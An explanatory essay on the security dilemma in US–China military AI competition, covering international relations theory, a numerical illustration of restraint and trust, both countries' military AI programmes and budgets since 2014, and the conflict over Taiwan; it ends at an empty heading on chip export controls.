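# The security dilemma in US–China competition over AI, and how leaders' limited awareness of it hampers de-escalation

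## What a security dilemma is and what leaders can fail to see in it

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so both may end up worse off. For example, a government that fears attack buys missiles. Its neighbour, unable to tell what the missiles are for, buys some too, and the first government takes this as proof that its fear was justified. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since the early Cold War to explain how two countries can build up arms and move towards a war that neither wants. More recently, they have applied it to the United States and China, the two leading producers of artificial intelligence (AI).

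One explanation for why leaders keep competing in a security dilemma is that they do not see it. *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (2023), a Duck of Minerva article by a former Pentagon official, calls a better understanding of the dilemma "the only near-term fix" for a growing risk of war between the two capitals. Another explanation is that leaders see the danger but compete anyway because they think falling behind would be worse. Better briefings and franker talks would help in the first case but much less in the second, where leaders would need some way to check what the other side is doing before they could safely hold back.

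### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries about attack or domination, so it acquires power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, none reaches a point where it has enough power. Herz had the atomic bomb in mind, though he thought the pattern was as old as human society. The Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian has since applied the idea to AI.

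The historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same conclusion in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he traced the problem to psychology. Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that Butterfield thought statesmen who know their own intentions to be peaceful assume that they look harmless, and cannot enter into the other side's "counter-fear". Butterfield called this the "irreducible dilemma" and saw no way out of it.

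According to Wheeler (2008), in *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place*, Herz believed that two adversaries could come to recognise each other's apparent hostility as a defensive response to their own actions, although he later lost confidence that the United States would act on this insight. If Herz was right, leaders differ in how well they see this, and those who see more should, other things being equal, show more restraint. Butterfield's view implies that the failure to see it is a constant of politics, in which case it cannot explain why one attempt at de-escalation fails and another succeeds.

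Robert Jervis, the American political scientist who did most to develop the idea of the security dilemma, built two models around it in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Booth and Wheeler describe both in Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022). In the spiral model, leaders mistake a rival's precautions for aggression, respond with arms or threats, and so produce the hostility they feared. In the deterrence model, the rival really is an aggressor (Nazi Germany is the usual example), and concessions encourage it to demand more. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the models are alike in that a government adopts a policy in the false expectation that the other side will comply. The mistake is to be firm with a frightened rival or to appease an aggressor. Leaders therefore have to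 work out which kind of rival they face before choosing a policy, because the wrong one makes matters worse.

The notes for a second course on MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception, and separate these from tragic spirals, which stem from security competition itself. This distinction matters for any claim about what leaders fail to see. A leader can correct a misperception by learning something, but in a tragic spiral there may be nothing left to learn. Both leaders may know that the other is frightened, and why, and still be unable to back down first safely.

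It is hard for outsiders to tell a security dilemma from a rivalry in which one side has aggressive aims, because both can produce the same visible events. In *The US-China Security Dilemma*, Tiong and Li (2023) of RSIS collect several exchanges that fit either description. In January 2023 the US Defense Department said that its changes to American forces in Japan would strengthen deterrence. A few days later China's Foreign Ministry described them as an attempt at "suppressing China's development". That May, Washington and Manila agreed new defence guidelines with a clause renouncing force except in self-defence, and Beijing complained that outsiders were treating the South China Sea as a "hunting ground". Tiong and Li read this as action and reaction between two basically defensive powers. The exchanges show that neither government persuaded the other of its account of itself, but they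 don't establish that either account was honest.

### Jervis's two tests

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked, if anarchy is so dangerous, "why are we not all dead?" His answer begins with Rousseau's Stag Hunt. A party of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post. But a hunter who suspects that somebody else will run off after a rabbit had better run first, or he will get nothing. The hunters may therefore lose the stag even though they would all rather eat stag than rabbit.

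In Jervis's account, the strongest pressure on states to abandon cooperation is the harm they would suffer if they held back and the other side did not. Unless a country can survive being cheated for a while, it cannot wait for clear evidence and must react to the first ambiguous sign. Jervis cites the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US margin was wide enough to survive one, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

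Jervis then proposed two tests of how severe a security dilemma will be. One is the offence–defence balance. The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This depends partly on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is well under a dollar, each reply can be smaller than the step that provoked it, and an arms race dies down by itself. The balance also depends on timing. When striking first gives an advantage, a crisis is dangerous even between states that would both prefer peace, because each has to worry that the other is about to attack.

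The second test is whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening others, an aggressor's purchases give warning of its plans, and a ban on offensive arms is an obvious treaty to sign. Many people have doubted that the distinction exists. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, a veteran of the interwar disarmament talks, said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis conceded that no clean definition was possible but thought Madariaga had gone too far. Tanks are ambiguous, but a fort is much less so because it cannot occupy another country.

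Putting the tests together gives four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and reasons to strike first | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

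Jervis offers Europe before 1914 as the nearest real case to the top-left box, because its leaders thought attack would win quickly and saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. He also says it would have belonged in the bottom-right box if those leaders had understood the technology they already had. Trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender, but the generals drew their lessons from Bismarck's short wars instead.

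### Why AI does badly on the second test

Things pass Jervis's second test because of some physical property that a foreigner can observe and an attacker cannot easily get around. Forts, for example, do not move. Russian railways used a wider gauge than their neighbours', which slowed any army invading across the border, including Russia's own. Naval treaties could work because ships are large and few. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and each side could count the other's ships.

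AI offers very little of this kind because it is general-purpose software, and the same model can help a hospital with its paperwork or a military staff with its target lists. In an early statement of the problem, the Lawfare essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) calls AI an "enabling technology" rather than a single weapon, because militaries build it into tanks, artillery, aircraft, submarines, command centres and supply systems. He identifies two uncertainties. The first is how a rival will use AI in battle. In the 1930s, every major power had a general idea of what radar, aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but most were still unprepared for the way Germany combined its forces in Poland and France. The second is how powerful the technology will become. He argues that the answers hardly matter to a strategist, because the uncertainty itself is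 enough to make a wary planner warier.

He guessed that the power would come from quantum computers and brain-like chips, but most of the progress since 2018 came from larger and better-trained models running on more conventional processors. This counts against his forecast, but it supports the argument that long-range forecasts of AI are unreliable and that military planners know it.

AI models are also hard to count. A model is a file, so nobody can check by looking whether a government has kept a promise to hold only one copy. Robert Trager, writing in the tribute from Immerman and colleagues, points out that software is usually easy to copy and spread. Jervis thought inspection could do a lot for states that would cooperate if they expected the other to, but software is also hard to inspect. An inspector can walk around a missile silo, but one who is given a drone's software may be unable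 to say what the drone will do after the next update. A military that hands over the software may also have given away what made it valuable. Trager describes the same problem with cyber weapons, where a state that announces what it can do helps its adversary fix the vulnerability.

Computer hardware is the partial exception, since chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture and ship. Meserole therefore suggested trading fairly freely in AI applications, restricting exports of the specialised hardware behind them, and setting up channels for the two governments to share information about whatever they restrict. He considered this only the least bad of three options. Full cooperation would require more trust than either country had. Full competition would be ruinously expensive and would shut down commercial markets, through which each government learns a good deal about what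 the other country's firms can do. But even a perfect count of chips would show only how much computing power a country has, not whether it is used for weather forecasting or war planning.

It is also unclear whether AI favours offence or defence. Trager thinks it might make the oceans "transparent", which would expose the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to survive a first strike. He also thinks autonomous systems might make retaliation credible where it would not have been before. The first possibility would favour offence and the second defence, so AI could belong in either box in the top row of the table. Scholars disagree about whether "AI arms race" is the right phrase for what the United States and China are doing, but the conditions for the two countries to frighten each other by accident exist either way.

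### Two kinds of unawareness

Jervis wrote that the security dilemma works "much more strongly" when statesmen do not understand it. He traced this failure to reasoning that seems like common sense to them. They want only to keep what they have, and they assume the other side knows this. They therefore believe their weapons could worry the other side only if it had hostile plans, so when it objects to those weapons, they conclude that it has such plans.

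His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested to Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, that only a nation contemplating aggression had reason to fear the treaty. Acheson agreed, and referred anyone who complained to a Biblical text: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this logic, any Soviet protest was evidence of Soviet guilt. Jervis adds that leaders who think this way will assume that more arms cost only money. When in doubt they will buy more, and they will neglect conciliation because they do not believe it can make them safer.

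Booth and Wheeler call the opposite quality security dilemma sensibility. It is a leader's intention and capacity to perceive the motives behind another state's military moves and respond to them, and especially to understand that fear may play a part, including fear the leader's own actions have provoked. They divide a leader's problem into a dilemma of interpretation, which is working out what the rival intends, and a dilemma of response, which is deciding whether to deter or reassure it. Sensibility mainly concerns interpretation, although the definition also requires leaders to act on what they see. Their model is Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to understand why Soviet forces frightened the West and offered to remove the most threatening of them.

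Sensibility to the security dilemma is different from trust. Jervis warned that leaders who are very alert to the dilemma are more likely to mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear. British statesmen of the 1930s had concluded that the First World War was an avoidable blunder, so they were predisposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

AI adds a second kind of unawareness, which classic writers on the security dilemma had little reason to consider. The generals of 1914 badly misjudged what machine guns would do, but they knew which regiments had them. A president or general secretary today may not know where AI is in use. If AI arrives inside existing equipment, as Meserole describes, it can enter a supply system or a command post through a routine upgrade. Commercial firms do much of the development, and none of this has to be reported to the leader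 who would handle a crisis.

Leaders may not see that the rival is afraid, or may not know what military AI their own country has, and either can happen without the other. An official with a complete inventory of the country's military AI could still be sincerely baffled that anyone finds it threatening, and another who is very alert to Chinese or American fears could have no idea what a contractor installed last spring. Leaders who cannot see the rival's fear misread the rival. Those who do not know their own systems may unknowingly give false assurances, and if the rival discovers the truth, it will probably conclude that they lied. Talking to the other side might help with the misreading, but it will not inform leaders about their own systems.

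### An illustration with numbers

A small example shows how much the failure to see a rival's fear can matter, and where it stops mattering. The numbers are an illustration and measure nothing in the real world. Suppose each of two states can hold back on military AI or race, and that a state which mainly wants safety values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
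| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is the Stag Hunt, in which both sides' first choice is mutual restraint. If p is the chance that the rival will match restraint, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if p is at least 2/3. A state that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, and thinks its rival will more likely than not match restraint, is still right to race if it puts that chance below 2/3.

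If being left behind becomes worse, so that holding back against a racer brings −4 instead of 0, restraint is worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4. It then beats racing only if p is more than 6/7, about 86%. Restraint requires more trust because the stakes are higher, even though neither side has become greedier or more suspicious.

A security seeker is a state that wants safety and would match restraint if it could trust the other side to keep to it. A greedy state would take advantage of restraint even if it felt safe. Suppose an observer starts out 70% confident that a rival is a security seeker rather than a greedy state, assumes that greedy states always arm, and then sees the rival arm.

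How much an observer should read into a rival's arming depends on how often security seekers arm. Suppose two observers are each 70% confident that a rival is a security seeker, and then both see it arm. The first has some security dilemma sensibility and knows that frightened security seekers arm very often, say 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, this observer's confidence falls only slightly, to 0.7 × 0.9 divided by (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1), or 68%, and restraint is still the better choice under the first set of values. The second observer reasons like Acheson, thinks the innocent have little cause to arm, and puts the figure at 20%. This observer's confidence falls to 0.14 divided by 0.44, or 32%, which is far below the two-thirds that restraint needs, so the second observer races.

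| Confidence that the rival is a security seeker | Observer who thinks seekers arm 90% of the time | Observer who thinks seekers arm 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% |
| After the rival arms once | 68% | 32% |
| After the rival arms twice | 65% | 9% |

In the last row, the rival arms again and the observer treats this as fresh evidence. Even the understanding observer's estimate then falls just below two-thirds, and the observer starts to race. Sensibility therefore delays racing by one round, which helps only if someone uses that time.

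With the higher stakes, restraint needs 86% confidence, and both observers began at 70%. They race from the start, one because it misreads the rival and the other despite understanding the rival's fear well. So the claim that unawareness blocks de-escalation can be true when leaders think they could survive coming second and false when they think it would be catastrophic. Finding out which applies to Washington and Beijing requires knowing how much each leadership believes it would lose by coming second in AI, as well as how well it understands the other's fears.

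### Greedy rivals and costly signals

All of this assumes a decent chance that the rival is a security seeker. The political scientist Randall Schweller, in a 1996 article with "What Security Dilemma?" in its title, argued that theorists had been too quick to assume this. If a state arms because it wants what others have, its neighbours are right to be alarmed. The conflict is real, and clearing up misunderstandings will not end it. In the example, he would say that a starting estimate of 70% is far too high. Booth and Wheeler accept part of this: once leaders have rightly judged a rival to be a threat, they face what Booth and Wheeler call a "strategic challenge", not a security dilemma. But they add that leaders may misjudge a rival and, by acting on that judgement, may turn it into the enemy they had imagined.

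John Mearsheimer makes a different objection, which people often confuse with the previous one. In a passage that Booth and Wheeler reprint, he says that the international system forces states "which seek only to be secure" to act aggressively, because the safest position is to be the dominant power. For Mearsheimer, a rival's motives hardly matter, because a security seeker will behave much like a greedy state, and p is low whoever is in charge. This is the tragic spiral again. If he is right, leaders with security dilemma sensibility would understand the race accurately but still be unable to leave it.

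The US–China case is hard to classify. The former Pentagon official writing in Duck of Minerva wants leaders to cultivate security dilemma sensibility, but also doubts that either country's intentions are purely defensive. The official points to Xi Jinping's instruction that the Chinese military be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and to signs that the United States may also want to revise the existing order. States can also have mixed motives. In the tribute from Immerman and colleagues, Booth and Wheeler recall that Jervis came to see the Cold War superpowers as security seekers on some questions, nuclear weapons above all, and as ideological enemies on others. He called this combination a "deep security dilemma", and it did not rule out arms control.

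Charles Glaser (the source of the terms "security seeker" and "greedy") and Andrew Kydd studied how a state can show which kind it is. Both kinds will say that they come in peace, so saying it conveys no information. A signal is informative only if a greedy state would have to give up too much to fake it, for example by making a deep cut in the forces it would need for an attack. In the example, suppose that 60% of security seekers would make such a concession and only 10% of greedy states would. On seeing it, the suspicious observer would raise its estimate that the rival is a security seeker from 32%, where it stood after the rival armed, to 74%, which is high enough for restraint under the lower stakes. A friendly speech that every state would make would leave the estimate at 32%.

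A concession large enough to convince a rival may also endanger the state that makes it. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) studied the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies, and concluded that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. When defence has a clear advantage, all states buy defensive arms, so only a very large concession distinguishes one state from the others. Jervis had suggested lowering the risk by breaking a large bargain into many small ones, so that a state gains little by cheating at any one step. He also admitted that leaders cannot bind their successors, a limit that no signal removes.

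The first of Montgomery's conditions is the one that fails for AI. A government can announce that it has deleted a model and keep a copy. It can promise that a system will only defend, then change that with an update. To send a costly signal in AI, a state would have to give up something in a way the other side can observe, such as access to a data centre or a deployment whose removal would be visible. The more useful the asset is, the harder it will be to persuade a general to give it up.

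## Military AI programmes since 2014

Since 2014 the United States and China have each justified military AI programmes partly by pointing to the other. The sequence began with the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in November 2014. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's strengths. American planners counted nuclear weapons as the first offset, and precision weapons, stealth and information technology as the second. They hoped to base the third largely on AI, robotics and autonomous systems.

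### The Third Offset and its Chinese readers

Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, used Chinese military journals, official plans, patents and press reports to study how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, understood the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon wanted to reinforce deterrence by gaining an advantage over strategic competitors, but PLA researchers followed the strategy closely and with some alarm. The PLA had failed to keep pace when computers and precision weapons changed warfare, and the researchers feared another "generational gap" between it and the United States, which they called the "powerful adversary". They also worried about a "technological surprise attack".

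The PLA also studied American projects that had already ended. In the mid-2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called Deep Green. Its designers wanted software that would suggest courses of action to a commander, predict how each might turn out, and so "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". About ten years later, Kania found several PLA authors analysing the programme in detail and thought the PLA might build something comparable.

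AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, impressed Chinese officers most. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's best players in 2017. The PLA held high-level seminars on the subject. One Chinese commentator likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander, and the PLA's Joint Staff Department wrote of AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command. AlphaGo had no military purpose, so the PLA's interest in AI was not only a reaction to the Pentagon.

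Two months after Lee's defeat, Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who led the Third Offset, described an American version of the same fear. He asked how the United States would respond if it used machines to help humans decide while "our competitors go to Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a classic security dilemma, since one state's faster machines push others to automate to keep up.

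Chinese officers were writing about much the same thing. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds and commanders can only supervise. Kania found that they had taken most of their concepts for combining humans and machines from American writing, yet read their discussion as a sign that the PLA might be readier than the US military to take humans out of decisions. Kania added that the PLA's habit of centralising command could make it reluctant to hand control to machines.

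### Plans on both sides, 2017 to 2021

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which applied computer vision to drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The first footage came from the war against Islamic State, so the immediate purpose had little to do with China. But Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran Maven, was also thinking about stronger opponents. Kania quotes him calling it "hubris" to suggest that potential adversaries were less capable of far-reaching innovation.

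Three months later the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the "premier global AI innovation center" by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Much of the plan was economic, but the government intended to use AI in command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. It also relied on military-civil fusion, its policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. One of Kania's examples is iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that obtained a licence for military work in 2014.

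In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that the PLA should speed up "intelligentization", according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Chinese doctrine treats this as the third stage of modernisation, after mechanisation and "informatization", the adoption of computers and networks. In intelligentized warfare, AI shapes weapons, command and planning.

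Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the science and technology commission of China's Central Military Commission, explaining the urgency by saying, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Liu had just urged the PLA to seize its chance, using an idiom that literally means overtaking on a bend. He both feared being overtaken and hoped to overtake, so readers in Washington could find evidence of whichever motive they expected. Kania reported both motives and concluded that the US military must recognise the PLA as "a true peer competitor". Most of Kania's advice was about competing, through research funding, talent and controls on technology transfer, but Kania also wanted Washington to explore ways of limiting the risk to strategic stability.

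China's defence white paper of July 2019 adopted the language of the country's military officers, stating that intelligent warfare was on the horizon and that China faced the risk of technological surprise and a growing generational gap. It also accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (April 2020), Kania wrote that China's own progress in advanced weapons was causing "intense concern" among its neighbours and competitors, although outsiders found it hard to judge how sophisticated the AI was.

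In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which the US Congress had created, published its final report. According to Scharre, the report has more than 700 pages, most of them about making the United States more competitive and getting AI into its forces, with one chapter on the risks of AI-enabled warfare. The commissioners expected Russia and China to field systems after "less rigorous" testing than America's. They wanted the US government to point out that unsafe systems "could risk inadvertent conflict escalation", in which steps not intended as escalation make a crisis worse. The commissioners understood that military AI might help start a war neither side wanted, but they still recommended adopting it faster.

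### Replicator and the 2026 strategy

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. A commentary in Defense One (2026) describes it as a strategic counter to China. Progress stalled, members of Congress criticised the initiative, and late in 2025 the Pentagon dissolved it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Officials asked for $54.6 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027, compared with $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

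The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) shows the thinking behind this growth. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the memorandum on 9 January. (The Trump administration renamed the Defense Department in 2025.) Hegseth names no rival state, but he writes that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future" and so "speed wins". He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. He lists testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

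Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how reliably a system does what its makers intend. He therefore knows the systems may misbehave and accepts that risk, which fits the view that leaders see the danger and compete anyway. But in the unclassified text he never considers how a foreign general might react to an American military that promises to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He also uses the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had advised governments in 2021 to avoid because it might encourage others to cut corners on safety.

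Qi Haotian, who teaches at Peking University and does not speak for the Chinese government, offers one Chinese view of these developments in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026). Qi writes that Washington is speeding up to preserve its advantages on future battlefields, and that each side tends to feel pressured by the other's new deployments and to devote equal or greater resources to catching up. Qi adds that Beijing has repeatedly denied seeking an AI arms race, but that neither side is willing to look weak.

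China has continued its own military AI programmes. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which covered AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. In September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets (The Decoder, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*). That December the Pentagon told Congress, in a passage about AI, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles, that China "continues to accelerate its development of military technology" (quoted in Deseret News, 2026). The Pentagon also thought that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI (DefenseScoop, *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*, 2025).

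On its page for the study of the PLA's requests, CSET writes that China's rapid prototyping "should further motivate U.S. leaders" to reform defence procurement and experiment faster. This may be sound advice, but it is also how one round of a spiral leads to the next, since a Chinese analyst could cite Hegseth's 30-day rule to argue for the same changes in China.

### Why outsiders cannot read the systems

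Jervis's second test is whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A drone's camera, for example, might send images to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. For each image, the network returns a list of objects, each with a position, a label such as "truck" and a score for how likely the label is to be right. A second program might then use the list to count a unit's own trucks for a supply officer, alert an intelligence analyst, add an enemy column to a commander's map or send coordinates to a missile battery. The same network can serve all these purposes, and keeping stock differs from choosing targets only in where the output goes.

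A software update can reduce human control over a weapon without changing its hardware. For example, a drone that may fire only after an operator approves the target (a human "in the loop", in military writing) could be updated to fire unless the operator objects within ten seconds (a human "on the loop"). Neither satellite photographs nor an inspection of the aircraft's exterior would reveal the change. Kania found the distinction between the two arrangements in the work of PLA theorists and in a patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones, but a patent cannot show which arrangement a unit is using.

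Any such knowledge would also go out of date quickly under Hegseth's strategy. Besides the 30-day rule, he requires designs that let other firms replace components at "commercial velocity".

Even the military that owns an AI system may be unsure how it will behave. Scharre cites a 2017 study in which JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, judged deep neural networks immature in reliability and ease of debugging. The group also doubted whether ordinary software testing would work on them. Models have become far more capable since, but testers still cannot predict from a network's parameters what it will do in every situation.

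Foreign analysts therefore depend on indirect evidence, and much of it shows what a military wants, which may differ greatly from what it has. Kania describes a team under Liu Zhong at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology that began work on command software in 2006. By December 2015 the team had reportedly finished a new system and given it to some units, at least as an experiment. Admirers called Liu's work an "external brain" for commanders, but Kania found little detail on what it could do. Requests for bids are also weak evidence of what a system can do, and parades show aircraft but not their software. An American planner who has to allow for the worst will assume that Liu's system works.

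### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre accepts that the United States and China are in a security dilemma over military AI, but does not think they are in an arms race. Most investment in AI is private and unrelated to weapons. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two comparable rivals at the same time, caused by their rivalry. Defence spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race growth exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre found no such growth in AI. Bloomberg Government estimated American military AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget.

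The newer figures are harder to interpret:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| US military research on AI, fiscal 2020 | $5 billion |
| DAWG budget, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| DAWG request, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion |
| Extra money for DAWG in the Senate committee's 2027 bill | $3 billion |
| PLA contract awards related to AI, 2023–24 | 2,857 notices |

On paper, the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would meet Wallace's criterion on the American side. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the request at $1.5 trillion, 42% above the current year's budget. DAWG alone would get 3.6% of the request, but its money is for drones and autonomy in general, so this share is only loosely comparable with Scharre's 0.7%.

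Congress looks unlikely to fund the Pentagon's request for DAWG. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon had put $53.6 billion of it into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" to pass one and expected a defence total closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026). Senate appropriators have proposed nearly $1.1 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. They would give DAWG an extra $3 billion, a small fraction of the request but thirteen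 times what the group had in 2026.

If $1.5 trillion is 42% more than the current budget, the current budget is about $1.06 trillion. A final total of $1 trillion would then cut it by roughly 5%, and $1.1 trillion would raise it by roughly 4%, before inflation. These totals do not cover exactly the same accounts, but neither comes near Wallace's threshold. The committee says in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that its proposal is the largest annual discretionary sum for defence in American history in real terms, but that it amounts to 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

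China announced defence budget increases of 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but short of an arms race. The announced total does not show what the PLA spends on AI, so researchers count contracts instead. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that CSET counted 2,857 awards to 1,560 suppliers. CSET looked more closely at 338 organisations that had won repeatedly and found that nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. The Chinese count cannot be compared with American dollar figures, because one award might buy translation software and another a controller for a drone swarm.

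By Wallace's measure, Scharre is still right about the money Congress seems likely to approve. But budgets may be a poor measure of competition in software. A shipyard has to build every destroyer separately, while a military that has paid for one good model can copy it to thousands of units and pay mainly for the computing power to run it. Scharre himself allows for an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, in which predator and prey each evolve to outrun the other and neither gains. He compares it to stock market "flash crashes", in which trading programs that act in milliseconds make prices drop suddenly. Nobody can halt two armies the way a regulator can suspend trading.

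Hurried testing could do damage sooner. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was involved. Belief in a race would add to this pressure, whether or not spending figures show that one exists.

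### Fear and the conflict over Taiwan

The United States and China would still disagree about Taiwan even if they understood each other's fears perfectly. China claims the island and has not renounced using force to take it, while the United States sells Taiwan arms and prepares for a war over it. Schweller's objection to security dilemma theory, that some states arm because they want what others have, is strongest in this case.

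The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress supports that view. According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the Pentagon found that in 2024 China had "tested essential components" of options for invading Taiwan, including strikes on US forces in the Pacific. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, concludes from it that the PLA is still progressing towards Xi's goals for 2027, despite purges of its leadership, and writes of a "relentless Taiwan-focused capability development deadline". If the PLA is working to a date that Xi chose, American restraint in AI would probably not slow it down. These are a rival's judgements, and the Pentagon has its own budget to defend, but the American programmes also focus on the region. The Pentagon intended Replicator's drones particularly for the Pacific, and the Senate committee's bill includes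 $1 billion for security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines.

Fear is difficult to separate from the conflict over Taiwan because the conflict produces it. PLA officers who expect to fight the US Navy for the island have good reason to dread falling a generation behind, as do American officers who expect to defend it to dread swarms of Chinese drones. The anxious passages that Kania found in PLA writing are therefore good evidence that its officers were afraid, but poor evidence that China wants only to be safe. The two governments do not even agree on what is "defensive". Washington sees drones that could sink a landing force as protecting the status quo, while Beijing sees them as helping to keep part of China separate.

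Some of the programmes fit neither explanation well. The PLA already wanted Taiwan before AlphaGo, and fear of an invasion does not explain giving chatbots to three million American staff. Enthusiasm for a useful technology and competition for money are more likely reasons. Kania expected the branches of the PLA to invoke intelligentization when competing with one another for resources. Scharre observed that American officials trying to hurry a slow bureaucracy are reluctant to describe AI as unreliable. Officials in either country may cite the rival's programme mainly because doing so helps them secure funding.

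Qi thinks the situation is "not simply a 'security dilemma'" and may be worse, because both sides want to use the technology to change the status quo in their own favour, not merely protect it. If so, franker explanations of motive would help less than the theory suggests, since some of each side's suspicions about the other are true. Qi still attributes much of the competition's pace to fear. Without trust or good channels of communication, both governments worry about falling behind and spend more, and they may "win the race but lose security".

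The dispute over Taiwan explains where the US and Chinese militaries expect to fight, and why neither will readily give up weapons that could decide a landing. It explains less well why both are rushing to field AI. A state that means to conquer or hold an island wants drones that work, and gains nothing from a war that begins because a program mistook a fishing boat for a warship. Each side is willing to field AI that isn't ready because it believes the other will do so first. The two governments could agree to limit this rush without settling Taiwan's future, much as the Cold War superpowers agreed on arms control while remaining enemies. Qi sees room for such cooperation but warns that recognising a common risk is not enough by itself to stop two suspicious governments from provoking each other.

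## Export controls on AI chips and China's responses

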